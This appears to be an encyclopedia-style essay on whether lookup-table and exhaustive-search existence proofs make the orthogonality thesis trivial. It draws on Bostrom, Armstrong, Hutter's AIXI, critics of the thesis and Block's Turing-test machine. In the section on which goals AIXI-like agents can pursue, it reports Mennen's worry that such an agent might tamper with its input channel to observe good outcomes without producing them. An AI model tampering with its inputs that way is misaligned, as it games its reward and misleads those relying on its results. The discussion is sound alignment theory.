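# Do lookup-table existence proofs make the orthogonality thesis trivial?

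## The orthogonality thesis and how a lookup table is used to prove it

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, nobody can infer from a machine's competence alone that it will behave morally. One argument for the thesis is an existence proof, which shows that at least one thing of a kind is possible but not how common such things are or what resources they require. The proof describes an idealized agent, in the simplest version an enormous lookup table, that does as well as possible at whatever goal its maker chooses. Critics accept the proof but object that engineers can learn nothing from it about systems they could build. The strength of this objection depends on what the proof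 establishes and which idealized agent it uses.

### Bostrom's formulation

The standard wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He restates this as the claim that an agent could "in principle" have "more or less" any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence.

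"In principle" in Bostrom's thesis means logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complex goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long if it could modify itself. Bostrom deliberately chooses strange examples of goals an artificial mind could have, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

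Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think rationality constrains ends as well as means. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. The man could still be an excellent planner, which is all that intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan impeccably but lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

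### The weak and the strong thesis

Bostrom's sentence leaves open how capable and how efficient the agent with the strange goal has to be. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses a thought experiment to separate two answers. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy leads to, and which policies lead to a high number. A policy here is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations an agent might have. These are ordinary factual questions, and an agent that pursued paperclips without payment would face the same ones.

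The weak thesis is that for each achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it well. The strong thesis is that such an agent need not be more complicated or inefficient than the goal requires. In particular, an agent that maximizes paperclips need not be unable to notice that paperclips are pointless. Neither thesis covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

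Both the weak and strong forms of the thesis are about which agent designs are possible. Arbital gives the thesis's form as "there exists at least one possible agent such that", which leaves open whether every architecture can take every goal and what anyone would want to build. The opposing view, the inevitability claim, is that every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with a particular goal or morality, such as valuing all sapient life. An existence claim can be proved by example, and idealized agents serve as the examples.

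Armstrong simplifies the task further in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that an agent can always be made stupider, so a proof only has to show that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that are cripplingly complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For each remaining goal, a proof therefore has to supply one agent that is very good at pursuing it.

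### An early version of the argument

The lookup table entered this debate before the orthogonality thesis had its name. In *Re: The Meaning of Life*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for transhumanist ideas, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) wrote that he could prove that a "giant hashtable-thermostat can maximize anything a computational mind can". A hashtable stores answers under keys that are used to look them up. His table would duplicate a mind's inputs and outputs, but it would have "no mind, but works as well". Its size would be finite, below a number he wrote as 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes.

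The dispute was about value, not orthogonality. Yudkowsky's correspondent had argued that many things can be maximized only by intelligence or something equally complex, and Yudkowsky asked why it should matter what does the maximizing. Two days later the programmer Hal Finney (1997), in *PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, quoted the sentence and explained how to make such a table for conversation. One would run every possible conversation through a conscious computer program and record each of its replies under "the conversation so far". The table could then keep up an intelligent conversation with a single lookup per reply.

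This would be incomplete as an argument for orthogonality. A table recorded from a mind behaves like that mind. If the inevitability claim were true, and every computational mind above some level valued all sapient life, then every table recorded from such a mind would act as if it did too, and none would be a capable paperclip maximizer. To cover "any goal", the argument needs table entries that come from somewhere other than an existing mind.

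### The proof from finitely many policies

They can come from arithmetic. Marcus Hutter presents the ideas needed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), as a preliminary to a theory of ideal agents. He observes that if an agent's inputs, outputs and lifetime are all finite, it has a finite number of possible behaviors, so anyone who knows the environment can find the best one by checking them all. Hutter's agents maximize a reward, but the same reasoning applies to any utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. The argument goes as follows.

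1. An agent makes $n$ decisions. Each time it takes one of $b$ actions, and between decisions it receives one of $m$ possible observations.
2. The number of possible histories of observations is then finite: $N = 1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{n-1}$. The agent's own past actions need no place in these histories because, as Hutter points out, one can work them out from the policy and the earlier observations.
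3. A policy that leaves nothing to chance assigns one action to each history. Anyone can write it out as a lookup table, a list with one stored action for each history and no computation beyond retrieval. There are $b^N$ such tables.
4. The environment fixes how likely each outcome is if the agent follows a given table. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability, and adding up, gives every table a single number, its expected utility.
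5. A finite list of numbers has a largest member. Some table therefore scores at least as high as every other.

The winning table also does at least as well in this environment as any agent that is not a table, including a superintelligence. An agent affects the environment only through the action it takes after each history, and some table on the list contains those same actions. If the agent picks some of its actions at random, its expected score is a weighted average of the scores of several tables, which cannot exceed the highest of those scores.

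No step of the proof depends on what the goal is. The utility function enters at step 4 as a set of numbers, one for each outcome, and step 5 holds for any such set. A best table exists if paperclips get a high number, if human happiness does, or if the numbers are chosen at random.

The fixed number of decisions does matter. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a goal that has no best policy when time is unlimited. The agent is rewarded only once, the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$. The reward is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. With a deadline, the best policy is to act at the last step.

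The assumption that someone already knows the environment matters even more. When the environment is also deterministic, the best policy is easy to derive, and Hutter comments that this unrealistic assumption "has trivialized everything".

### A table with seven entries

An agent faces a machine with a lever, a lamp and a closed box. It pulls the lever three times, each time left or right. Before the second and third pulls, the lamp lights up red or green with equal chance. On the first pull, left drops a paperclip into the box and right does nothing. On the later pulls, left drops a paperclip if the lamp is green, and right drops one if it is red. The agent never sees inside the box.

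With two possible observations and three decisions, a table has $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ entries, and with two actions there are $2^7 = 128$ tables. Here are the best tables for two opposed goals.

| Lamps seen so far | To get the most paperclips | To get the fewest paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| none | left | right |
| green | left | right |
| red | right | left |
| green, green | left | right |
| green, red | right | left |
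| red, green | left | right |
| red, red | right | left |

A program can find the left-hand column by brute force. It runs each of the 128 tables through the four equally likely pairs of lamps and averages the number of paperclips, which takes 512 short calculations. It then selects the one table that averages three paperclips. For the opposed goal, the program repeats the calculations with a minus sign in front of the paperclip count and selects the one table that averages zero. The two tables differ in all seven entries, but they are equally long and take the same amount of computation to find.

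This does not depend on the goals being opposed. If the goal is to have exactly two paperclips in the box, five of the 128 tables guarantee it, such as the one that makes a paperclip on each of the first two pulls and none on the third. Any tie-breaking rule can choose among them. The list also includes the less competent agents in Bostrom's graph. For the goal of having the most paperclips, the tables' averages range from zero to three in steps of a quarter, with at least one table at every step.

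The table grows quickly with the number of decisions. With ten possible observations and 100 decisions, it needs $1 + 10 + \dots + 10^{99}$ entries, or about $10^{99}$, of which the agent looks up exactly 100 in its lifetime. The proof still holds because the table is finite, although it may well be too large to fit in the physical universe.

Getting from here to the weak thesis requires two further premises. The first is that achieving the best possible score is enough to make an agent intelligent. Bostrom's definition names activities (predicting, planning, reasoning from ends to means), and retrieval from a list is none of these. Armstrong's criterion is more permissive, since it requires only that the agent effectively achieve its goals in general situations, whatever its inner process. Similarly, Hutter's formal ordering ranks one policy as at least as intelligent as another if it brings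 at least as much expected reward in every circumstance. The table would do much worse under a definition that also counts the resources an agent uses. The second premise is that the table selected for a goal thereby has that goal. This is far from obvious if, for example, the goal is to make paperclips and the table contains no mention of them.

### The table, the search and AIXI

Lookup tables, unlimited search and a mathematical model called AIXI are unrealistic in different ways, but writers on orthogonality often mention them together as if they were interchangeable.

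The finished table consists only of stored entries. Using it takes almost no computation, and no entry refers to a goal or to a model of the world. Someone who wants a table for another goal has to write a new one, as the seven reversed entries above illustrate.

Exhaustive search, which works out the result of every available policy and chooses the best, is the reverse case. The program can be very short, but it takes a long time to run. Its inputs are a description of the environment and a utility function, and changing the goal means changing only the utility function. A faster procedure, expectimax, makes the same choices. It starts from the last decision and works backward, taking the best action at each of the agent's turns and the average over observations at each of the environment's turns. For the lever machine it has to consider 32 complete courses of events instead of 512, but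 for ten observations, 100 decisions and two actions there are still about $10^{129}$. A search can fill in a table in advance or compute each action when it is needed. One of Armstrong's own idealized agents is of this kind. It is a computer of unlimited power, placed outside the universe and given a decent understanding of physics, which advises an obedient agent inside the universe.

Both the table and the search rely on somebody's knowing the environment. AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward maximizer, drops this assumption. At every step it receives an observation together with a reward, which is simply a number, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon. Since it starts in ignorance of how the world works, it weighs every computable hypothesis about the world, each in the form of a program, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Its choice of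 policy, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V(p,q).$$

Here $q$ ranges over all programs that fit everything observed so far, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q in bits, and $V(p,q)$ is the total reward that policy $p$ would collect from then on if $q$ were the true environment. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI takes the first action of the highest-scoring policy, receives the next observation and reward, discards the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation.

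AIXI is the best possible agent in a narrower sense than the table is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this weighting of hypotheses, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Hutter illustrates this with two worlds. In one, the first action "0" brings reward forever and "1" brings none, and in the other the rewards are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well, however clever it is. The table avoids this risk because the person who filled it in knew the world. AIXI also cannot run on any computer, because its sum ranges over infinitely many programs and no algorithm can determine in general which of them will ever produce an output. The search would eventually finish, though it would take absurdly long, whereas no finite time is enough for AIXI.

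AIXI-tl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, with a maximum program length $l$ and a maximum computing time $t$ per step. The algorithm first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs, no longer than $l$, that it can prove never overestimate the reward they will get. This excludes good programs that have no short enough proof. At each step, it runs every remaining program for at most $t$ units of time and takes the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate. Each step takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^{l}$ time, and the one-time proof check beforehand takes even longer. Measured by those provable estimates, AIXI-tl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

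Armstrong grants that some readers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending. He bases his theoretical argument on AIXI, AIXI-tl and a related class of designs called Gödel machines. He reasons that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that these methods work for any such signal. The argument has the same structure as the lookup-table argument, with the reward signal in place of the utility function.

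### What "any goal" covers

The substitution limits which goals the agent can have, however. According to Arbital, AIXI-tl can only pursue direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework the design to pursue a goal like creating massive diamonds out in the world. If a camera feed of diamonds brings the same reward as actual diamonds, the formula treats them the same.

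Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any utility function over the entire history of actions and observations, as long as it satisfies a continuity condition that rules out cases like the endlessly postponed reward. They prove that an optimal policy then exists. This widens the range of goals considerably, but *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Alex Mennen, 2012) had already raised a difficulty with an earlier proposal of this type. The utility function still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside it. Mennen expected such an agent, given the chance, to tamper with its input channel so as to observe good things instead of bringing them about.

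None of this refutes the weak thesis, which requires only one suitable agent, of any design, for each goal. But AIXI and AIXI-tl alone support orthogonality only for goals about an agent's own inputs and actions, and most of the goals people worry about, including making paperclips, are not of that kind. The finite table does not have this restriction. In the lever example, the paperclips fall into a closed box and the agent sees only lamps, yet there is still a best table for filling the box and another for keeping it empty, though whoever writes either table must know in advance exactly what the lever does.

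## The charge that the proof makes the thesis trivial

A critic can accept every step of this proof and still object that it is too easy. The full objection is as follows.

1. Lookup tables and unlimited searches count as intelligent, because they get the best possible results.
2. For every goal, there is a table or a search that pursues it as well as any agent could.
3. So the orthogonality thesis is true.
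4. No step of the proof depends on how an agent achieves its competence.
5. So the proof gives no information about the goals of systems that achieve their competence in some particular way, such as learning from data or planning with limited memory.

The first three lines are the defender's own argument, and the critic adds the last two. Line 5 does not automatically follow from line 4, because a proof that ignores mechanisms can still apply to all of them. The table argument, for example, also shows that no agent of any design can score higher than the best table. Its conclusion about goals is much weaker, because it shows only that one suitable agent exists for each goal, and that agent works by retrieval. An agent that works differently might be unable to have the same goal. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that a large AI system would have to consist of many parts with signal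 delays between them, and that some moralities might make those parts fight each other instead of cooperating. This could not happen in a table, because it has no parts that could fight.

A defender might try to avoid line 5 by changing line 1, but this creates a dilemma. If intelligence requires using time and memory economically, neither the table nor the search is intelligent, and the proof no longer provides an intelligent agent for any goal. If intelligence depends purely on results, the proof works, but only because "any level of intelligence" now includes things that nobody could build. A milder requirement that intelligent agents predict consequences and choose among them would exclude the table but arguably not the search. The critic would then make the same complaint about agents that succeed by trying everything.

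The dilemma threatens only this proof, and the thesis could still hold if the proof fails. To escape the dilemma, a defender needs a definition of intelligence strict enough to exclude lookup tables, and a separate argument that agents who meet that definition can have more or less any goal.

### Who has made the charge

Critics have usually made parts of this argument, and some object to more than lookup tables. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel (2012) debated Bostrom's paper in the year it appeared. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and Goertzel chaired an AI company called Novamente. Goertzel said of the thesis, "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He wanted to know whether any level of intelligence was likely to go with any goal in practice, and he doubted it. He proposed instead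 an interdependency thesis, that levels of intelligence in the actual world will be "highly correlated with various probability distributions over the space of final goals".

Goertzel's thesis and the weak orthogonality thesis can both be true. Suppose that 1,000 simple systems have goals of every kind, while 990 of 1,000 superintelligent systems have roughly the same goals as their makers and the other ten have the goal of making paperclips. Intelligence and goals are then strongly correlated, but capable paperclip maximizers are still possible, and they would be possible even if none of the 1,000 superintelligent systems had that goal.

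Goertzel offered little evidence for interdependency. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would have a "really stupid" goal, such as tiling the cosmos with Mickey Mice. He also argued that calculating the digits of pi does not require superintelligence, so a superintelligence built to do it would probably end up with a less idiotic goal once it was connected to the real world. Muehlhauser replied that he did not see why a system would judge its own final goal stupid and replace it, since keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

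Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, argues that something possible "in principle" can be too unlikely to matter. Classical thermodynamics, for example, allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about it. The example supports his point, but it does not show that capable agents with strange goals are that unlikely. Physics gives a reason to think the chicken extremely improbable, and nobody has a comparable calculation for agents. His better argument is that future AI systems will start out as systems that people build, teach and use, not as random draws from the space of possible minds, so the contents of the whole space don't "really matter much".

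Goertzel allows that some pairings of intelligence and goal might be physically possible and yet extremely unlikely. His objection does not rest on lookup tables or unlimited computing power in either text, so a proof of orthogonality for agents that fit inside the universe would answer the complaint about tables but not his.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a view related to his. It calls the story of a superintelligent paperclip maker highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The unlimited search does have that separation, but the lookup table has no distinct parts for knowledge and values.

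Anton Geraschenko's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016), a comment on the Arbital article, came closest to the argument above. He worried that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to use it, and that they may not notice the switch. Later in the same exchange, he wrote that the argument from agents with unlimited computing power makes orthogonality true when "mind space" is "broader than what we care about", which is the second half of the dilemma. In the same comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument leaves out efficiency.

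The AI researcher Nora Belrose later called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused", according to *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, a post that defends the thesis. One commenter on the post agreed with Belrose that the thesis is trivial, writing that it may be true of all possible intelligences but is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that an AI system will have bad goals.

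### Four meanings of "trivial"

These critics are making at least four different complaints, and the table argument does not support them all equally.

One complaint is that the thesis is true by definition. Geraschenko pointed out that if the range of goals is "whatever goals powerful cognitive agents can have", then the thesis is a tautology. The table argument comes close to being one too. If "intelligent" means scoring high on some utility function, and an agent's goal is whichever function its table scores highest on, then all that remains is a very short proof that a finite list of numbers has a largest member.

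The Arbital article says the thesis should be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", and describes a discovery that would count against the thesis. Agents that pursue paperclips might turn out to have special difficulty keeping that goal, or designing successors that share it, while agents that value all sapient life had no such trouble. A finished table cannot have this difficulty, because it does no reasoning about its future goals or anything else. If tables are enough to prove the thesis, then such a discovery is irrelevant to it.

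"Trivial" can also mean too obvious to need defending, and whether the thesis is obvious depends on the audience. Armstrong defends it partly because some writers reject it. He cites Kornai, who starts from an argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. The table argument does little to make the thesis obvious to these writers, because they can deny that a table is intelligent.

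It does support the complaint that the thesis, proved this way, is uninformative about real systems. In another comment on Armstrong's draft, someone raised the possibility that no system can improve itself beyond a certain level without philosophical ability, and that this same ability reliably leads it to settle on one particular goal. Armstrong thought this very unlikely, but the commenter disagreed. The table proof cannot help settle this disagreement, because the finite list of policies contains the same best policy for making paperclips whether or not the hypothesis is true.

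Probability theory makes the point exact. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the goals of real agents depend on their intelligence, $I$ the hypothesis that they don't, and $S$ the fact that the table proof succeeds. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(I \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid I)} \cdot \frac{P(D)}{P(I)}.$$

The proof would succeed under either hypothesis, so $P(S \mid D)$ and $P(S \mid I)$ both equal 1, and its success does not change the odds of $D$ against $I$.

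The proof does count against a third hypothesis, the strictest form of the inevitability claim, on which no possible intelligent agent could lack a moral goal. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to this hypothesis, 30% to $D$ as a fact about real agents only, and 60% to $I$. If they accept that tables are intelligent and have goals, the proof reduces the first figure to zero and raises the other two to about 33% and 67%, so $D$ is still half as likely as $I$. "No information" in line 5 is therefore slightly too strong, since the proof removes one reason for expecting real systems to be moral, that every possible kind of intelligence requires morality.

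An experiment could change the odds much more. Suppose engineers try to train 20 highly capable systems, each with a different strange goal, and succeed every time. If the chance of this is 1% under $D$ and 50% under $I$, the odds of $D$ against $I$ fall from 1 to 2 to 1 to 100. The numbers are invented, but the odds change because the result is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and the table proof provides no such result.

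The remaining complaint is that people prove one claim and then use another. A proof about lookup tables can't establish this, because the charge is against particular writers and has to be checked against what they wrote. The mistake is easy to make, since "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* called the existence reading "trivially true", noted that it does not prove that all goals are equally likely, and suspected that arguments typically rely on something stronger.

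In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel quotes a sentence in which Bostrom compares a superintelligence that values human welfare with one that values only the decimals of pi. Bostrom says that the second is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build. The existence proof supports, at most, "no less possible". It does not support "technically easier", because the best table for pi and the best table for human welfare have the same number of entries. Goertzel complained that Bostrom gave no evidence for the sentence. Still, Bostrom presents the second claim separately, with its own "probably", so a reader who thinks that orthogonality has proved it is confusing the two claims without his encouragement.

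A theory can also have a trivial part without being flawed. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* compared the thesis to natural selection. "What survives, survives" is trivial on its own, but this doesn't refute evolution, because the theory also includes mutation. By the same reasoning, an argument about AI risk can start from a trivial form of orthogonality as long as its author states and defends the other premises.

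### Tables that get their sums wrong

We can test line 4 by running the same construction on something other than a goal. Suppose the available actions include typing an answer to a question. From the list of all possible tables, cross out every table that would ever answer "What is 2 + 2?" with anything but 5. The remaining list is finite, so one of its tables scores at least as high as the rest at making paperclips.

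Giving the wrong answer need not make this table much less capable. Its entries are independent, so it can type "5" when someone asks for the sum of 2 and 2 and still fetch four screws for a job that needs two and two. The reasoning that supported orthogonality therefore also implies that a very high level of intelligence can go with something that passes for the belief that 2 + 2 = 5.

Circular preferences work in a similar way. An agent that prefers a cup to a bowl, a bowl to a plate and a plate to a cup will pay a cent to swap its cup for a plate, another to swap the plate for a bowl, and a third to get the cup back. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the cup a higher number than the bowl, the bowl a higher number than the plate, and the plate a higher number than the cup. The proof therefore cannot pick out a best table for them. But one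 can keep only the tables that make these trades and choose the best paperclip maker among those, which will lose three cents a round but otherwise be very good at making paperclips.

Geraschenko also asked about an agent that maximizes phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. Phlogiston does not exist, so every table scores zero and all of them tie for best. The weak thesis excludes this case because it covers only achievable goals, but the proof's arithmetic still works.

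Nobody takes the first of these tables as a reason to expect capable AI systems to be bad at sums, so it would be inconsistent to take a table of the same kind as a reason to think they might want paperclips.

Arbital anticipates the comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 and accepts part of it. The article's simplest argument for orthogonality is that the space of possible minds is very large. If a description of a mind is a million bits long, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible descriptions, and the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Arbital grants that this argument works equally well for any property and would persuade a skeptic of only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. It grants the same about the simplest argument in the tradition of David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot settle what to want. On this argument, something in a mind causes it to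 rank curing cancer above making paperclips, and a mind with different causes would rank them differently. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic, because something also causes a mind to answer 4 when asked for 2 + 2, and a mind with different causes would answer differently.

Arbital replies that its later arguments do not extend to false sums. An agent that wants paperclips, and knows that scientific research leads to more of them, has the same reason to do research as an agent that wants happy people, and is at no disadvantage in doing it. There is no obvious parallel argument for an agent with false arithmetic. Reflection also affects beliefs and desires differently. An agent that believes the sky is green, but allows that it might be blue, has reason to check a sensor and change its mind. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to make this desire depend on a sensor, since it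 would expect fewer paperclips as a result. Finally, researchers can describe agents that work equally well with any utility function given as an input, but nobody has a straightforward design for an otherwise effective agent that takes the value of 2 + 2 as an input.

This is a good reply for agents that calculate. An exhaustive search lets us choose the utility function but not the arithmetic, and a search that added two and two to make five would miscount paperclips and rank some policies wrongly. The parity test is therefore a problem for the table but not for the search. But each of Arbital's differences concerns how an agent works: what it infers, how it checks its beliefs, and which of its parts are replaceable. A table has no arithmetic to corrupt and no beliefs to check, so wrong sums and strange goals are equally easy to write into it. A defender who uses these differences to accept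 a paperclip goal but reject false sums is no longer relying on the table.

Geraschenko compared arguments from the size of the space of minds to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because "there are so many integers". Every integer above 1 has exactly one. He suspected that there are similar theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. The comparison is fair to the argument from size, but the table proof identifies the best table for each goal and doesn't rely on the number of possible minds. A theorem of the kind he suspected would therefore need a definition of cognitive power that excludes tables, or a definition of goals under which tables have none.

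### What defenders concede

Defenders of the thesis have granted much of this. Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that the argument from the size of the space of minds may be too crude to be more than an "intuition pump", though he thought it useful against people who assume that every AI will want the same thing. When Geraschenko asked about powerful agents that cannot reason about themselves, Yudkowsky answered that such agents may exist "in math-space" without this being a practical truth about most AI systems in the long run. The critics draw the same distinction between mathematical possibility and practical truth, but about a different property.

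Armstrong uses the critics' word in the draft of *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he introduces AIXI and its computable relatives and then concludes that "in the extreme theoretical case, the Orthogonality thesis seems trivially true". He immediately adds that the problem with these agents is the enormous computing resources they need, and asks for agents that could exist in the real world.

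In the published paper, Armstrong says only that the thesis "seems true" in the extreme case, and moves the word "trivially" to a more realistic one. In that case, programmers build an AI around a prescriptive utility function, meaning one that they give the AI and that determines what it pursues. The thesis would be trivially true of that AI because the programmers could replace the function with any other. This would not follow for an AI whose utility function is merely descriptive, meaning an observer's summary of preferences the system has for other reasons, because rewriting the summary would not change the system.

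In the published paper, Armstrong also writes that his results make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build but do not prove it. He says the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. Many proposed designs, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, have no separate utility function to replace, and neither do humans. He therefore sets the easy case aside and argues for orthogonality in what he calls "these harder circumstances".

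## Whether a table or an exhaustive search is intelligent

The defender starts by counting lookup tables and unlimited searches as intelligent because of the results they get. Philosophers were arguing about such tables in connection with the Turing test decades before Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

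### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. People can type only finitely many series of sentences in an hour. A huge team of programmers picks out the series that are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

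The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He adds in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be just as elementary. His verdict therefore also covers the table in the orthogonality proof, which is filled in by a brute-force calculation rather than by programmers.

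Block's general conclusion, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could respond identically to every possible input, with one fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. He thinks Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent, so the processing need not resemble a human's, but it must involve more than retrieving sentences.

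Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if it is too big to exist, because he is criticizing a definition. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to reply sensibly to anything", a machine with that ability would be intelligent whether or not anyone could build it. The machine would be enormous. Block's rough figures are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and perhaps 100 sentences in an hour, which makes $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Bostrom's "in principle" also means logically possible, so defenders of orthogonality cannot dismiss Block's table for its size, especially if they offer a giant table as an example of an intelligent agent.

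They can, however, object to Block's use of "intelligence", by which he says he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The orthogonality thesis is about levels of intelligence, and on Armstrong's criterion an agent's level depends on how effectively it achieves its goals. A table that has no thoughts could be at the top of that scale. Block's argument therefore counts against the table mainly for readers who think intelligence requires some thinking, as Bostrom's definition seems to imply.

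### Two replies to Block

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its inner process. He argues that the example therefore supports some version of behaviorism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

Block mentions two ways the machine's conversation might differ from a person's. It cannot discuss this week's news if the programmers recorded its tape last year, and it has nothing left to type when the recorded hour is over. Block thinks neither matters, since intelligent people can be ignorant of the news and no person can talk forever. But if such failures do disqualify the machine, the orthogonality table is better off, because it has an entry for every possible history in its lifetime, including every possible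 news bulletin. On Ben-Yami's view, retrieval alone doesn't disqualify the table, so its defender has to show only that it never behaves stupidly, which is easy for the world the table was made for but harder for any other.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) estimates that a complete tree of replies for a one-hour test would have about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes. A much smaller program would not do, because chatbots that rely on a few scripts and tricks are easy to expose. He then describes how the complete table could be produced without any writers. Suppose a computer model of a person is possible, and a model of Aunt Bertha repeats a cycle of reading a message, updating its knowledge and replying. Programmers sometimes speed up a cycle by "unrolling" it, which means writing out its repetitions as separate instructions. Because the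 test and the messages have a maximum length, an automatic procedure could unroll the whole model until every possible series of messages had its own instruction, which would make it the lookup table. No step of the procedure changes any reply, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table.

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence, because the program could lose its intelligence gradually. At the start, one set of instructions handles every message. Each round of unrolling replaces some of these general instructions with instructions for particular cases. Critics who think intelligence is largely a matter of handling many cases with few instructions can say that each round removes a little of it.

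McDermott also limits his conclusion to tables that could be unrolled versions of a plausible person. Most possible tables would produce gibberish, and he does not credit those with mental states. The table in the orthogonality proof is an unrolled version of the exhaustive search that fills it in, not of a person. If McDermott is right that unrolling preserves intelligence, the table is exactly as intelligent as that search.

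### A measure that counts only results

Some AI researchers have proposed definitions precise enough to apply to tables and searches. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so every additional bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in an environment that takes 15 bits to describe and nothing anywhere else, while a generalist earns 0.1 in a 5-bit environment. The specialist scores about 0.00003 and the generalist about 0.003, a hundred times as much. For similar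 reasons, Legg and Hutter assign a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations.

The formula contains no term for memory, computing time or method. Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they "simply do not care" whether an agent runs a clever algorithm or consults a gigantic lookup table. AIXI gets the highest possible score because the measure comes from the same equations. Nobody knows how a human would score, but Legg and Hutter suggest that the score might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses.

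A finite table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The table gives AIXI's action for every possible history up to step $n$, and the same fixed action at every later step. It gets the same reward as AIXI in the first $n$ steps. Because the total reward in each environment is limited, the amount it can miss afterward shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. No computer could work out the entries, but such a table is logically possible.

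The winning table in the orthogonality proof may score much lower. It is the best table for one known environment, but its entries could be useless in all the others, which would put its score closer to Deep Blue's. A defender can fix this by choosing the table with the highest weighted average score over many environments, which must exist because the number of tables is finite. But this table, like AIXI, is not certain to be the best in the actual world.

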